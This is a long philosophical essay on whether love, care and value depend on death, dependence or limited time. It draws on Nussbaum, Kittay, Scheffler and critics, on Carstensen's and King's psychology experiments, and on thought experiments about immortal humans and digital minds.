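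But everything on Fischer's list is a form of vulnerability. He shows that immortals could have courage and serious marriages if they could suffer pain, loneliness and failure. He doesn't discuss beings who needed nothing and whom nothing could hurt, and his reply gives no reason to think that they could have courage or serious marriages. His reply therefore weakens Nussbaum's remark about mortality more than her remark about finitude in general.

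Much of what Nussbaum says elsewhere concerns vulnerability. In an interview with Bill Moyers, quoted in Brain Pickings' *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on How to Live with Our Human Fragility* (2014), she compares a good person to a plant rather than a jewel, because being good means trusting things outside one's control that may shatter one. The opposite view goes back to Socrates, who held that nothing can harm a good person. In *Compassion*, Nussbaum traces a tradition from him to the Stoics that regarded compassion as unworthy of both the person who feels it and the person who receives it. The two views are connected because compassion responds to what has gone badly for someone else, and would be a mistake if nothing that matters could ever go badly.

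### What Nussbaum took back

Nussbaum later abandoned her argument that friendship, love, justice and the virtues as humans know them would not survive the removal of death. Ferrero, listing philosophers who think that death is constitutive of human values, cites pages 225 to 232 of *The Therapy of Desire* and notes a "later recantation" in her 1999 *Reply to papers in symposium on Nussbaum, the therapy of desire*, which appeared alongside Fischer's comments, and in her 2013 essay "The Damage of Death". All the passages about the virtues that Fischer quotes come from those pages, so the recantation applies to them.

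Nussbaum's 2013 essay opens the collection *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*. According to Soifer's 2017 review of the collection, the essay includes a section in which Nussbaum criticises the views of "a younger Martha". She also rejects Williams's claim that immortality would have to be tedious. She had always thought Epicurus was wrong to say that death is nothing to us, but she now gives somewhat different reasons and credits Fischer with part of the change.

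Fischer had pressed Nussbaum on this point with an example about love. A woman's daughter dies in an accident while trekking in the Himalayas. Five minutes later the mother, at home in the United States, dies of a heart attack, before any news could have reached her. Fischer thinks something terrible still happened to the mother, at least during those five minutes. If he is right, loving someone exposes a person to more than grief, because the loved one's misfortunes are also hers, whether or not she hears of them. Fischer then argues that if an event far away can be bad for someone who never experiences it, an event after her death might be too. Nussbaum still resists this last step, insisting that being unable to receive the news is different from not existing.

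She still thinks that a life's narrative structure contributes to its value, and that death can damage that value by interrupting it. A second review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her conclusion that most deaths are bad for people "because they interrupt their cherished projects". She also still doubts that immortality would be desirable, but her reasons have changed. Soifer reports that she considers three situations. One person might live forever while everyone around her ages, as Calypso would have done with a mortal husband. A small group might live forever, perhaps the rich at the expense of the poor. Or everyone might live forever. The world might be unable to support this, and it might damage relations between generations, including having and raising children.

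Nussbaum's remaining worry about children is more about dependence than death. If nobody died and the planet filled up, people would have to stop having babies, and the relationship in which one person needs another most would disappear. Fischer points out that overpopulation arguments assume that humanity could never settle elsewhere or find new resources. For digital minds, the limit would be computing power and energy rather than living space. But a parent who lived forever could still love her child as well as any other parent, so the loss would fall on a society that had no more room for children.

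### Kittay and her daughter

In a later book, Nussbaum writes that infants cannot imagine human interdependence because they don't yet know that human life is "a life of need and reciprocity" (quoted in Farrell 2013). The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has spent much of her career thinking about a life in which the need is permanent. Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and cerebral palsy, doesn't speak, and as an adult needs help to eat, wash and dress. Sesha loves music and is openly affectionate with the people close to her. Kittay writes about her in *Love's Labor* (1999) and *Learning from My Daughter* (2019).

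Kittay starts from the fact that everybody depends completely on someone else at some point. Nobody survives infancy alone, and most people need looking after again when they are ill or old. She objects that political philosophers usually describe society as cooperation among independent adults and treat dependence as an exception. In her view people are equal partly because each of them is some mother's child, kept alive by another person's work. That work makes the carer dependent in turn, since somebody who spends all day looking after Kittay's daughter Sesha has less time to look after herself. Kittay therefore thinks that society owes care to carers, a principle she calls "doulia", after the doula who looks after a mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

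On this account, dependence contributes to care by giving one person a claim on another, often on someone in particular who is in a position to help. It also calls for trust, because Sesha cannot check what her carers are doing, and for close attention to what another person wants. Kittay describes how Peggy, who looked after Sesha for decades, learned this attention from Sesha's inability to keep up. While working hard to get Sesha through some walking exercises, Peggy realized that she was imposing her own pace, and she resolved to do things Sesha's way, slowly.

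Kittay's examples suggest that the good in needing help lies mostly in the response. If nobody had answered Sesha's needs, they would have been a disaster for her and had no value. In *Learning from My Daughter*, Kittay also argues that care is complete only when the other person takes it up, so someone who forces help on an unwilling recipient has not fully succeeded in caring. Calypso's care for Odysseus fails in this way. She pulled him out of the sea after a shipwreck, fed him and loved him, and then offered him eternal life, but he spent his days weeping on the shore because he wanted to go home.

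A mother who secretly makes her child ill so that she can nurse him creates more need, attention and dependence, and this is abuse. Nussbaum considers removing a need in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), where she says that if Sesha's condition were curable, the right thing would be to cure it. Whatever one thinks of that as a judgement on Sesha's present life, a cure would hardly destroy what she and her mother have had together. They would need to find new things to do for each other, as most parents and children do when the children grow up.

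In one sense, dependence is probably part of what care is. To care for somebody is to answer some need of theirs, and nobody can do that for a being with no needs. But only the person receiving care has to be needy. Calypso can rescue Odysseus without needing rescue herself. Love is also wider than care. People go on loving friends who need very little from them, and Aristotle thought that even someone who had every other good thing would not choose to live without friends.

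Some disabled people object to making dependence so central. Activists for independent living have fought for decades against the assumption that disabled adults passively receive other people's kindness. For many of them, independence means being in charge of one's own life, including directing one's own assistants, even if one needs help getting dressed. Kittay sympathises, but she points out that this ideal leaves out people like Sesha, who will never direct her assistants. The disagreement matters for her account because it shows how easily dependence becomes subjection. Kittay says that a relationship of unequal power need not involve domination, but does when the stronger party uses that power against the weaker party's interests.

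### A mind that cannot starve

Suppose that a digital mind called Otto runs on machines in a warehouse. Otto cannot starve. If the power fails, he stops, and when it returns he starts again without having felt hungry. But he needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and somebody to pay the bills. He cannot get any of these by himself, so he depends on others far more than a human hermit does. Digital minds need others, so it is a mistake to argue that they must be poorer in love because they need nobody.

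A better objection is that Otto's dependence is the wrong kind. A man on a ventilator depends on the electricity company, but the company doesn't care for him in Kittay's sense, and he feels no particular affection for it. A technician who replaces a disk in the warehouse may have no idea that Otto's memories are on it. For Otto's dependence to give rise to care, somebody would have to keep him running for his own sake, and he would have to be able to notice this and accept or refuse it. Neither condition involves hunger. A patient on a drip may feel none and still depend on the nurse who changes the bag. Hunger helps babies because it makes them cry and brings their parents, but Otto could ask for help in words.

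Otto's operators also have a power that Sesha's carers never had. Peggy had to find out how Sesha liked to do things, because she could not make Sesha like the exercises. The operators might be able to change what Otto likes. They could also pause him for a year, or make him grateful for whatever they gave him, and then his gratitude would be no evidence that they had looked after him well. Kittay's condition that power must not become domination would be harder to meet in his case. Operators might still meet it by agreeing to limits on what they may change, but good intentions would not be enough.

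If Otto's only friends are other digital minds, and automatic systems maintain them all, none of them needs the others to survive, and their friendships are optional in Nussbaum's sense. But the same is true of most adult friendships in a prosperous city, where people buy their food from strangers. Those friends still need each other to live well, because they need company, advice and somebody who knows them. Whether Otto needs such things depends on how his designers made him. If they made him perfectly content to be alone forever, friendship would matter less to him, as it would to a human with the same temperament.

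Otto may lack a childhood. If he began as a finished adult, nobody brought him up, and he is nobody's child in the sense that matters to Kittay. This is a loss of relational goods, both for him and for whoever might have raised him. His designers could avoid it by giving new minds a long period of dependence, which seems reasonable if growing up among others helps such minds form characters of their own. It would be much less reasonable to make them helpless only so that somebody could enjoy being needed, because that would be uncomfortably similar to the mother who makes her child ill.

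A human friend of Otto's would also face Aristotle's puzzle. She might wish him every improvement his designers could offer and later find that he had become too clever or too quick for them to have anything to say to each other. Aristotle would expect the friendship to end at some point. But Kittay, a philosopher, and her daughter, who has never spoken a word, plainly love each other. If a human and a vastly more capable digital mind ever loved each other in the same way, the human would be in the daughter's position and need things done slowly.

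## Scheffler's immortals and limited time

Nussbaum gave up the claim that human values depend on death, but Samuel Scheffler took it up again in 2013. In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, the chapter that contains his arguments, he grants that fearing death is reasonable and expresses qualified sympathy for Williams's view that death gives life its meaning. Elina Makropulos valued things for a long time and then stopped, but Scheffler doubts that a being who could never die would value anything in the first place, including another immortal. He concludes in *Death and the Afterlife* that people can lead lives full of value only if they themselves die and others live on.

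### Stages, danger and scarce time

One of Scheffler's three arguments starts from the stages of life. People are born, mature, decline and die, and he thinks each stage has its own tasks and rewards. Learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for her mother. He argues that a life without an end would lose the structure that makes such things achievements, and he compares an endless life to a circle without a circumference.

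Scheffler also argues that ideas such as loss, illness, injury and risk get much of their meaning from people's knowledge that they can die at any moment and certainly will in the end. For beings who could not die, it would be unclear what these ideas meant, and so also what health, safety and benefit meant.

The argument that matters most for love is about temporal scarcity, or having less time than one needs for everything one values. Time is "the ultimate scarce resource", and every human decision uses some of it. Because people can't do everything, they have to work out what is worth doing and caring about. Scheffler doubts that beings with unlimited time would be guided by ideas of value at all. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with the political philosopher John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce. Scheffler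 includes love and intimacy among the things people value because of their place in limited lives.

Scheffler's argument is about necessary immortality. Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, quote a footnote in which he assumes that a person either dies or lives forever with no risk of death at any time. They find this too strict, because most people who hope for longer lives only want death to stop being inevitable. They accept it for the sake of argument, since anyone who can defend a life that cannot end should easily be able to defend one that could end but doesn't have to. But an objection to the first kind of life need not apply to the second, so Scheffler could be right about beings who cannot die and still have shown little about digital minds.

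In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Someone who values a thing is also liable to have feelings about it, thinks those feelings are deserved, and treats facts about the thing as reasons to act. Scarce time matters most for the reasons to act, because these compete when people make decisions. It is less clear why unlimited time should stop an immortal from being delighted when her brother walks in, or from thinking that he deserves it. Scheffler would need a further argument to show that the feelings depend on scarcity too.

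### May on love among immortals

The philosopher Todd May applies the point about time to love in an interview with Matt Bieber of *The Believer* that appears in The Dish's *Love In The Time Of Immortality*. May says that "Love is not a promissory note", and thinks that part of loving someone is the urgency of recognising that they may not always be there. An immortal might grieve when a lover left. But if everybody were immortal, the lover might come back in five years or in twenty thousand, so the present moment would matter less and love would be diminished.

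This argument has some force. Many people ring their mothers more often after a frightening diagnosis. But a man who does so may have loved his mother just as much before, and the diagnosis may only have stopped him from putting off the call. If so, urgency prompts people to act on their love but isn't part of it. Lacking that urgency would still be a serious matter for immortals, because a friendship consists partly in how the friends treat each other. Two friends who always put off seeing each other until the next century would have a poor friendship, whatever they felt.

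May's claim also depends less on death than it first seems to, because a person who "may not always be there" might leave rather than die. May reaches a conclusion about immortals only by adding that no parting between them need be final. Several replies to Scheffler are relevant to that added premise.

### Stages without an end

Niko Kolodny, who edited Scheffler's book, answers all three arguments in a commentary printed with it. A page of reading notes headed *Kolodny, Niko* (2014) outlines his answers. He responds to the argument about stages by saying that a life could have infinitely many of them.

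This seems right, and Scheffler's circle is a misleading comparison. A line that starts somewhere and never stops has no midpoint, but its points still come in an order. An immortal could be a child, then a student, then a parent, then something nobody has yet thought of, and each stage could take its character from the ones before it. Danaher, who accepts much of what Scheffler says about danger and scarce time, makes a similar point in his IEET post. An immortal could not be middle-aged in the sense of being halfway through life. Couples would not grow old together, and no one would nurse a dying parent. It would be a pity to lose these forms of love, but people would still fall in love, bring up children and get to know them as adults.

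Ferrero objects to the idea that a life needs an ending to be coherent. A story can reach a resolution and continue, as harmonies do in music that could repeat forever. Nobody has to make sense of a whole life at once. People try to keep their commitments consistent over a limited stretch of past and future that moves forward with time. They outgrow what they cared about at fifteen, and can only guess what they will care about in forty years. An endless life could consist of such stretches, each overlapping with the next.

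If Ferrero is right, immortals should be careful what they promise. A mortal who vows to love someone until death is mostly promising years she can roughly imagine, while an immortal who vowed to love someone forever would be committing a future self whose concerns she could not predict. The immortal might do better to promise a hundred years and then renew the promise.

Oskam and Buben raise a more radical objection, which they take from the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Bergson distinguished time as people measure it, like a line cut into segments, from duration, the continuous flow that they live through. People become adults gradually, and Bergson's example is puberty, for which the body has been preparing since before birth. Oskam and Buben conclude that stages are abstractions, which people mostly impose when they look back, and that immortals could impose them just as well. They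 also borrow the philosopher Timothy Chappell's comparison of a life to an indefinitely long rope whose overlapping strands are the person's projects. They add that death cuts the rope, usually through several strands at once, rather than completing it.

The remark about death is good, but the rest proves less than it seems to. Stages of life can differ even if the change between them is gradual, just as day differs from night despite dusk. A child who reads her first page aloud is proud at the time, partly because of what people expect at her age. Kolodny's reply is simpler and stronger because it accepts Scheffler's claim that life has stages and denies only that there has to be a last one.

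### Danger without death

Kolodny replies to the argument from danger by saying that loss and injury could exist among immortals and might even be worse for them. Fischer made much the same reply to Nussbaum. Ferrero explains why immortals could suffer loss. He distinguishes three kinds: pain, disappointment, and loss of standing through betrayal, neglect or abandonment. Each can happen at a particular time, whatever happens later. A husband who abandons his wife has still abandoned her even if he comes back. This also answers May, because a reunion after twenty thousand years would be a new event, and the years before it would still have been lonely.

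Scheffler could resist by questioning whether immortals would feel pleasure and pain. Greene quotes his remark that this is not "a trivial assumption". Greene thinks the remark makes sense only if an immortal's brain would have to work very differently from a human one, and it is hard to see why it would. Beings who felt nothing might well have no use for the idea of harm, but that would be because they lacked feeling, not because they lived forever. For digital minds, lifespan and feeling are plainly separate, because having a backup of a mind doesn't settle whether it can be hurt.

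According to Oskam and Buben, the stakes would be higher for immortals than for mortals. A mortal's regrets end when she dies, but an immortal who had lost someone's affection for good might be haunted by the loss forever. She would have to go on remembering it, though, and if her memory faded as Greene describes, her regret would fade too. Immortals would therefore not necessarily have eternal regrets, but unlike mortals, they would have no guarantee that their regrets would end.

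Contingent immortals would also be in danger of death. Ferrero points out that they could survive forever only through skill and luck, and would have far more to lose than people who were going to die anyway. The people who love them would have more to lose too. A woman whose husband dies at seventy may have lost fifteen years with him, while the widow of a contingent immortal may have lost thousands.

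### Scarce opportunities

Kolodny replies that valuing may well require scarcity, but that time is not the only thing that can be scarce. Scheffler concedes in a footnote that immortality would not remove every form of temporal scarcity, but he thinks it would remove the most important one.

Ferrero agrees with Kolodny and tries to say exactly what deliberation requires. He pictures a life as a route through branching paths. Some choices close off other paths for good, and some of what lay along those paths has no equivalent elsewhere. Whenever both things are true, opportunities are scarce, even if the person has endless time. The time to catch a particular train is short, however long the traveller is going to live. Opportunities are abundant, by contrast, when three conditions hold:

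1. Choosing one option costs nothing, because the others are equivalent to it or will come round again.
2. There is room for mistakes and delays.
3. There is time to take all the options, in any order.

A mortal can be in this situation too. A man who spends a month on an island with three beaches, and has had enough of each after a week, has time to spare although the month will end. So a limited life is neither necessary nor sufficient for scarce opportunities. Ferrero thinks choice, risk, urgency and regret make sense because opportunities are scarce.

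The most serious objection to Ferrero is that in endless time every possible situation would eventually recur, so an immortal could take any path she had missed. Ferrero quotes a line from Jorge Luis Borges's story about immortals, "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men", and complains that philosophers assume this without arguing for it. Endless time might equally repeat a fixed cycle of events, or keep bringing new situations and never return to old ones.

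He is right that endless time alone doesn't guarantee recurrence. Counting upwards from one goes on forever and never gets back to one. Nor does a lasting possibility of reunion guarantee that it will happen. Suppose two parted lovers have a one in four chance of meeting again in the first century, and the chance halves every century after that. The chance that they ever meet is then at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to a half. May could say that even a chance of reunion makes a parting less painful. But mortals who separate usually have some chance of getting back together too, and they are often still desperate.

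Ferrero only conjectures that an immortal life of this kind is possible, and thinks it is up to his opponents to show that the idea is confused. He doesn't claim that such a life would be good. People often name friendship as a good that could never run out, but he warns against relying on this example, since everyone's experience of friendship comes from short lives.

Oskam and Buben give a simpler reply on scarcity, again drawing on Bergson. Time flows in one direction, so even an endless life contains chances that pass. Nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have stopped, and nobody can put time into all their projects at once. But the passing of time isn't enough to make a moment scarce. If tomorrow's walk will be just as good as today's, someone who misses today's loses almost nothing. A scarce moment must also contain something that later moments won't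 replace, so the Bergsonian reply needs Ferrero's condition.

### A child's first year

Suppose that Vera and Emil cannot die, and know it. They have a daughter, Ida, who cannot die either but starts life as helpless as any other baby. An observatory on a distant island offers Vera a year's work, starting the month after the birth. It makes the same offer every year and always will. Vera has unlimited time to be an astronomer and unlimited time to spend with Ida. But Ida will have only one first year, and if Vera misses it she can't make up for it later, however long they both live. So Vera has a reason to stay at home now that doesn't depend on either of them being mortal.

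Vera's case also partly supports Scheffler. Greene quotes the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who thought that deathless people would stop asking whether to do this or that and ask only which to do first. Vera's choice is like that. She can postpone the observatory, but a mortal mother might have only one chance to go to the island and have to give it up. Vera's staying at home therefore shows less about what Ida means to her. If sacrifice is one way people express love, immortals would have fewer occasions for it, though most parents would probably accept that in return for not having to choose.

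Emil's choice is harder. In the same months, his oldest friend, Jonas, becomes severely depressed and wants him nearby. Ida's first year has 8,760 hours, and Emil will be awake for about 5,840 of them if he sleeps eight hours a night. Sitting with Jonas takes some of those hours away from Ida. He might sometimes take her along, but he would still be attending to one of them at the expense of the other. Living forever gives him unlimited time after that year but no extra time during it. Scheffler thinks that immortals would have little experience of tragic or even difficult choices, but Emil has a difficult one and would have others for as long as he cared about more than one person.

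A single year matters even in a relationship that will never end, and even though Ida won't remember it. She is hungry and frightened during that year, and somebody has to come when she cries. How much this matters doesn't depend on whether the year is two per cent of a fifty-year shared life or no measurable part of an endless one.

Vera and Emil could also have another baby. They might enjoy that baby's first year just as much, but it would not be Ida's. Her first year is scarce for them because they care about her in particular. If any baby would do, Vera could go to the observatory and be there for the next baby's first year instead. Scheffler holds that people come to value things because their time is scarce. This case partly reverses his explanation, because the time is scarce only once Vera and Emil value Ida.

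Scheffler could answer that creatures who had never lived under a time limit would not have come to care about anyone in particular. The best evidence against this is Kolodny's observation that small children are intensely attached to their parents before they grasp that they will die. Kolodny allows that someone might explain this away by claiming that children understand more about death than they show, or that they don't really value anything yet. Neither explanation is easy to believe of a two-year-old who screams when a parent leaves.

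Greene sees a further difficulty in Scheffler's appeal to people's awareness of death. If awareness alone were enough, an immortal person who believed she was mortal would value things as mortals do. Scheffler therefore has to say that her values would be misplaced, because a life can have value only if its time really is limited. If Vera learned that she was immortal, it would be strange to tell her that she had been wrong to care about Ida.

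Ferrero accepts one plausible version of the claim that love needs limits. He thinks love, friendship and care find their fullest expression only in response to the losses and hard choices that scarcity brings. Jonas's illness gives Emil a chance to show how much the friendship matters to him, but he has to give up something else to take it. If no opportunity could be missed and nobody could be harmed, people might still be fond of one another, but they would have much less to do for each other. Digital minds would not automatically be in that position, because even one that ran for ten thousand years would have only one chance to help a friend through a particular bad winter, at least if it had no copies.

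Kolodny notes that even if Scheffler is right that an endless life would be worthless, people could still regret that they cannot have a good endless life. They could also keep wishing for life to last a little longer without ever wishing for it to last forever. Many people feel this way about those they love. A man whose wife is dying wants another year with her, and at the end of that year he would want another. He never has to want eternity, so an argument against eternity gives him no reason to stop wanting more time with her.

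### Those who come after

Scheffler's companion thesis is that people's ability to value things depends on others outliving them. He asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He expects that most people would be profoundly dismayed and that many activities would seem less worthwhile. Cancer research, for example, might take generations to succeed, and even an immediate cure would help people only briefly. He concludes that our confidence in our values depends much more on other people's survival than on our own. *After the Meteor Strike*, a review in the London Review of Books, suggests that this may not surprise parents.

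In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether it would console people to know that nonhuman persons would succeed them. Shiller's proposal raises a similar question for the last humans. Some of the dismay in the asteroid case comes from the sudden deaths of everyone one loves, which a gradual, voluntary decline in population would avoid. The rest of the dismay probably depends on what a person cares about. A composer might be glad to think that anybody at all would be listening in three hundred years, but someone who had spent her life keeping her grandparents' language alive, hoping her descendants would speak it, might find little comfort in machines that spoke it fluently.

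## Experiments on imagining a shorter or longer future

Psychologists can change how much time people think they have left and see whom they then want to spend it with. The best-known research of this kind comes from the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen. Her socioemotional selectivity theory says that people who see a long future ahead want to explore and meet new people, while people who see a short one focus on what matters to them emotionally, especially their closest relationships. She developed it to explain why older people tend to report higher emotional well-being than younger people, despite the hardships of age. In her view, a person's age matters less than how much time they think they have left.

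### Half an hour to spend

Carstensen's usual test is a single question. In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) put a version of it to Americans during and after the worst of the pandemic. Participants imagined having a free half hour that they wanted to spend with someone. They could chat online with a member of their immediate family whom they hadn't seen recently, a recent acquaintance with whom they seemed to have much in common, or the author of a book they had read. The relative represents emotional closeness, and the other two represent exploration. Someone choosing at random would pick the relative one time in three.

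Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson used the task in 1990. Older people usually favour the relative, while younger people's choices are more evenly spread. But when younger people imagined they would soon move to a new place, they chose much as older people do. In 1999 Helene Fung, Carstensen and a colleague asked older people to imagine that their doctor had phoned with news of a medical advance that would let them live far longer than they expected. These older people then chose much as younger people do.

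Nobody dies in the story about moving. People's choices change because they think something is about to end. A necessarily immortal person could also have one last week in a town she loved, so the result is a better fit for Ferrero's view that scarce opportunities matter than for Scheffler's view that death does.

News of a medical advance may change when people act on their love without changing how much they love. In the story about the advance, some people given more years would apparently rather talk to a novelist than to their own brother, which looks worse for long-lived beings. But someone who expects to see her brother for decades loses little by talking to the novelist today. Likewise, the man who rings his mother after a frightening diagnosis may love her no more than he did before.

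### The pandemic surveys

Imagining a phone call is a weak substitute for facing real danger. Fung and Carstensen had already found that younger people made choices similar to those of older people during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong and shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jiang and Carstensen expected the same in 2020, when the coronavirus made people of all ages think about dying. They expected the usual age difference to return once vaccines arrived. They registered these predictions before collecting data, ran two surveys in each period, and excluded anyone who had caught the virus or whose family had. The table gives the share of each age group who chose the relative.

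| Survey | People | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

As Jiang and Carstensen had predicted, the differences between age groups were statistically significant in 2021 but not in 2020. However, older people chose the relative more often than younger people in all four surveys, by 11 points in April 2020, and a non-significant result in a small sample does not show that there was no difference.

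With the two surveys from each year pooled, the share of young adults choosing the relative fell from about 65 to about 54 per cent, while the share among the over-sixties barely changed, from about 74 to 72 per cent. Carstensen's theory predicts this pattern, because the pandemic should have changed the outlook of the young most. But a rough calculation from the published percentages puts the growth in the gap between young and old at about ten points, with a margin of error of about eleven points either way. The result therefore fits the theory but is not conclusive. Recruitment also varied, since the first survey included university students and the last used a different online platform from the others.

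Jiang and Carstensen also compared people by vaccination in the June 2021 survey. Among the 348 who were fully vaccinated, 49 per cent of the young and 73 per cent of the old chose the relative. Among the other 142, the figures were 57 and 65 per cent, which was not a significant difference. They suggest that vaccination brought the age difference back. But only 58 people in this second group were young and about 37 were old, far too few to detect an eight-point gap. Most people had also chosen whether to get vaccinated, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

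Even if the shift among young adults is real, it may have little to do with their own deaths. In April 2020 a healthy student of twenty had more reason to fear for her grandmother than for herself. The lockdown might also have kept her from seeing her family for weeks, and the option in the question was a relative "you have not recently seen". Her choice could reflect her own shortened future, her grandmother's, or simply that she missed her. The difference matters for the claim that love needs limits, because the relevant limit could be on the student's life or on her grandmother's. If the danger to the grandmother explains the choice, someone who could never die would have the same reason to call.

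### Close or only familiar

The relative in Carstensen's task is closer than the other two people, but also more familiar. Winet and O'Brien (2023), in *Ending on a familiar note*, give a reason to think this matters. In eight preregistered experiments with 5,889 people in all, they studied how people choose between new activities, such as trying a popular restaurant, and old ones, such as going back to a place they know. A sense that something was ending made people more inclined to repeat what they already knew.

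A person who is about to leave a city may want to go back to her usual café for the same reason that she wants to see her sister. The shift towards close relatives therefore seems less peculiar to love, but it still matters, because going back to familiar people is a large part of keeping up a relationship. To find out whether endings favour love as such, an experiment would have to separate closeness from familiarity, for example by offering a person the choice between a dear friend and a neighbour whom she has known for just as long and finds dull.

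Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues, in *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults*, asked whether it takes effort to choose close partners when time seems limited. They ran one experiment with 101 younger adults and another with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Thinking of time as limited moved people towards close partners, but only if they were not already worn out from exercising self-control. The samples are small, especially in the second experiment, but if the finding holds, it suggests that people work out how to use their limited time. Tiredness may make a man worse at working out that he ought to see his sister before he leaves, even though he loves her no less.

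*Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* reports that individual macaques have fewer partners as they get older and prioritise the important ones, much as humans do. Monkeys presumably don't reflect on how many years they have left. The paper suggests instead that ageing animals benefit from being selective because they have less energy and weaker immune systems. However, *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* reports that wild macaques' networks shrink with age, but not because the animals become more selective. It adds that general decline and growing selectivity can produce much the same social pattern.

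Some of the difference between older and younger humans might therefore come from ageing bodies rather than from thoughts about time, which would weaken any argument from the age difference alone. Ageing would not explain the results with imagined moves and medical advances, because reading about an imagined future does not make anyone's body older or younger. The experiments that change what people imagine are better evidence about limited time than any comparison of young and old, even though the situations are made up.

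### Tombstones and toasters

Choosing a relative over a novelist shows what people want to do with their time, but not whether they find life more valuable when they think of it as short, which is closer to Scheffler's claim. King, Hicks and Abdelkhalik (2009) tested that idea in *Death, Life, Scarcity, and Value*. Shoppers tend to think more highly of things that are rare or that they might lose. They reasoned that death makes life scarce, so being reminded of it should make life seem more valuable.

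In one study, 281 undergraduates did a word-search puzzle online. Some searched for words about death, such as "tombstone", and the rest for words about pain, such as "headache". They then rated how meaningful and satisfying their lives were on four measures, each scored from 1 to 7. The students who had searched for death words gave higher ratings on all four. Their life satisfaction averaged 5.01, against 4.46 for the other group, and the smallest of the four differences was 5.47 against 5.19. Another 89 people did the same puzzles and then rated products such as toasters and alarm clocks, and the death words made no difference to those ratings.

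These effects are modest, and the groups were uneven, with 169 students given the pain puzzle and 112 the death puzzle. If the researchers meant to divide students evenly at random, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times, and the paper does not explain it. They may have planned unequal groups. But if some students gave up on the death puzzle, those who finished it may have been happier to begin with, and would have rated their lives higher whatever the puzzle was about.

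King and her colleagues then tested the reverse effect. If people associate scarcity with value, then making life seem valuable should bring death to mind. The researchers recruited 86 adults in public places in Columbia, Missouri. One group read that the organs in a human body were worth $45 million, or 400 Porsches. Another read that the chemicals in it were worth $4.50, about the price of a Big Mac meal. A third group read nothing. Everybody then completed word fragments, such as "coff_ _", which can become either "coffee" or "coffin". Five of the fragments could be completed as words related to death. People who had read about the $45 million completed an average of 2.30 of them that way, compared with 1.84 for the Big Mac group and 1.70 for those who had read nothing.

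In the last study, 133 students wrote for three minutes about why human life is meaningful, wrote for three minutes about why it isn't, or wrote nothing. Those who argued that life is meaningful produced an average of 2.0 death words, compared with 1.2 in each of the other two groups.

King and colleagues contrast these results with terror management theory, which says that people are frightened by knowing they will die and protect themselves by clinging to their beliefs and culture. The theory can explain the first study, since insisting that one's life is wonderful could be a defence against fear. It has more trouble explaining the other two. If being told that a human is worth no more than a hamburger threatens people's beliefs, the people told this should have thought about death most, and they didn't. However, the results may have more ordinary explanations. A price list for human organs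 might make anybody think of corpses, and it is hard to write about the meaning of life for three minutes without thinking of death.

Even if King's interpretation is right, it supports Scheffler less than he might hope. The heuristic is a rule of thumb for estimating how good something is from how rare it is. It often works, but shops exploit it when they announce that only two coats are left, since scarcity doesn't make a coat warmer. If reminders of death work in the same way, they raise people's estimate of life without necessarily making it more accurate. White's complaint about inferring that goods are good because they are fragile applies here too.

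The reverse results pose more of a problem for Scheffler, because in them valuing something makes it seem scarce. King and her colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people earned a large reward for spotting a certain kind of image or item and then underestimated how often it had appeared. Similarly, their baby's first year was scarce for Vera and Emil because they already loved her. The experiments show only that people link scarcity and value in both directions, not which came first.

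None of these studies included questions about love. Thinking of death improved students' opinion of their own lives but not of toasters. The most useful follow-up would have been to test whether it also improved their opinion of a friend.

### From less time to no deadline

Everyone who took part in these experiments knew they would die, and the researchers changed only how much time they thought they had left. Scheffler could say that even the youngest participants had grown up knowing about death, and that this lifelong knowledge is what allows them to value anyone at all. Experiments of this kind can neither support nor refute that claim, because they include no one who expects to live forever.

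The experiments do support the worry that immortal friends would keep putting each other off, since people who think they have plenty of time are somewhat more willing to leave seeing their families until later. But people already have ways of dealing with this that don't involve thinking about death, such as routines. A young woman who chooses a novelist's company over her family's in a survey may still have lunch with her parents every Sunday out of habit. Two immortal friends could also keep a standing appointment.

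The choice that Carstensen counts as exploration can also lead to love. One of the three people is an acquaintance with whom the chooser seems to have a lot in common, and most friendships begin with such an acquaintance. People with long futures invest in these acquaintances because they have time for a friendship to develop. A person who always chose her family would miss any friendships that might have followed, so an immortal being could end up with more close relationships than a mortal has, though perhaps with less time for each at any given moment.

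Nobody has shown that a digital mind would respond to endings as humans do. That would depend on how its designers made it. If it did, it would still face some endings despite having a backup, such as the deaths of human friends. A mind that expected to run for ten thousand years would give priority to contact with a friend of eighty-five, because that friend had less time left.

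## C. S. Lewis's grief and the possibility of loss

Scheffler and Carstensen start from the limits on a person's own remaining time, while Martin Hägglund, a Swedish-born philosopher who teaches comparative literature at Yale, starts from the loss of somebody else. In *This Life* (2019), he argues that people can't care about something they could never lose. He takes much of his evidence from religious writers because they have the most reason to disagree with him.

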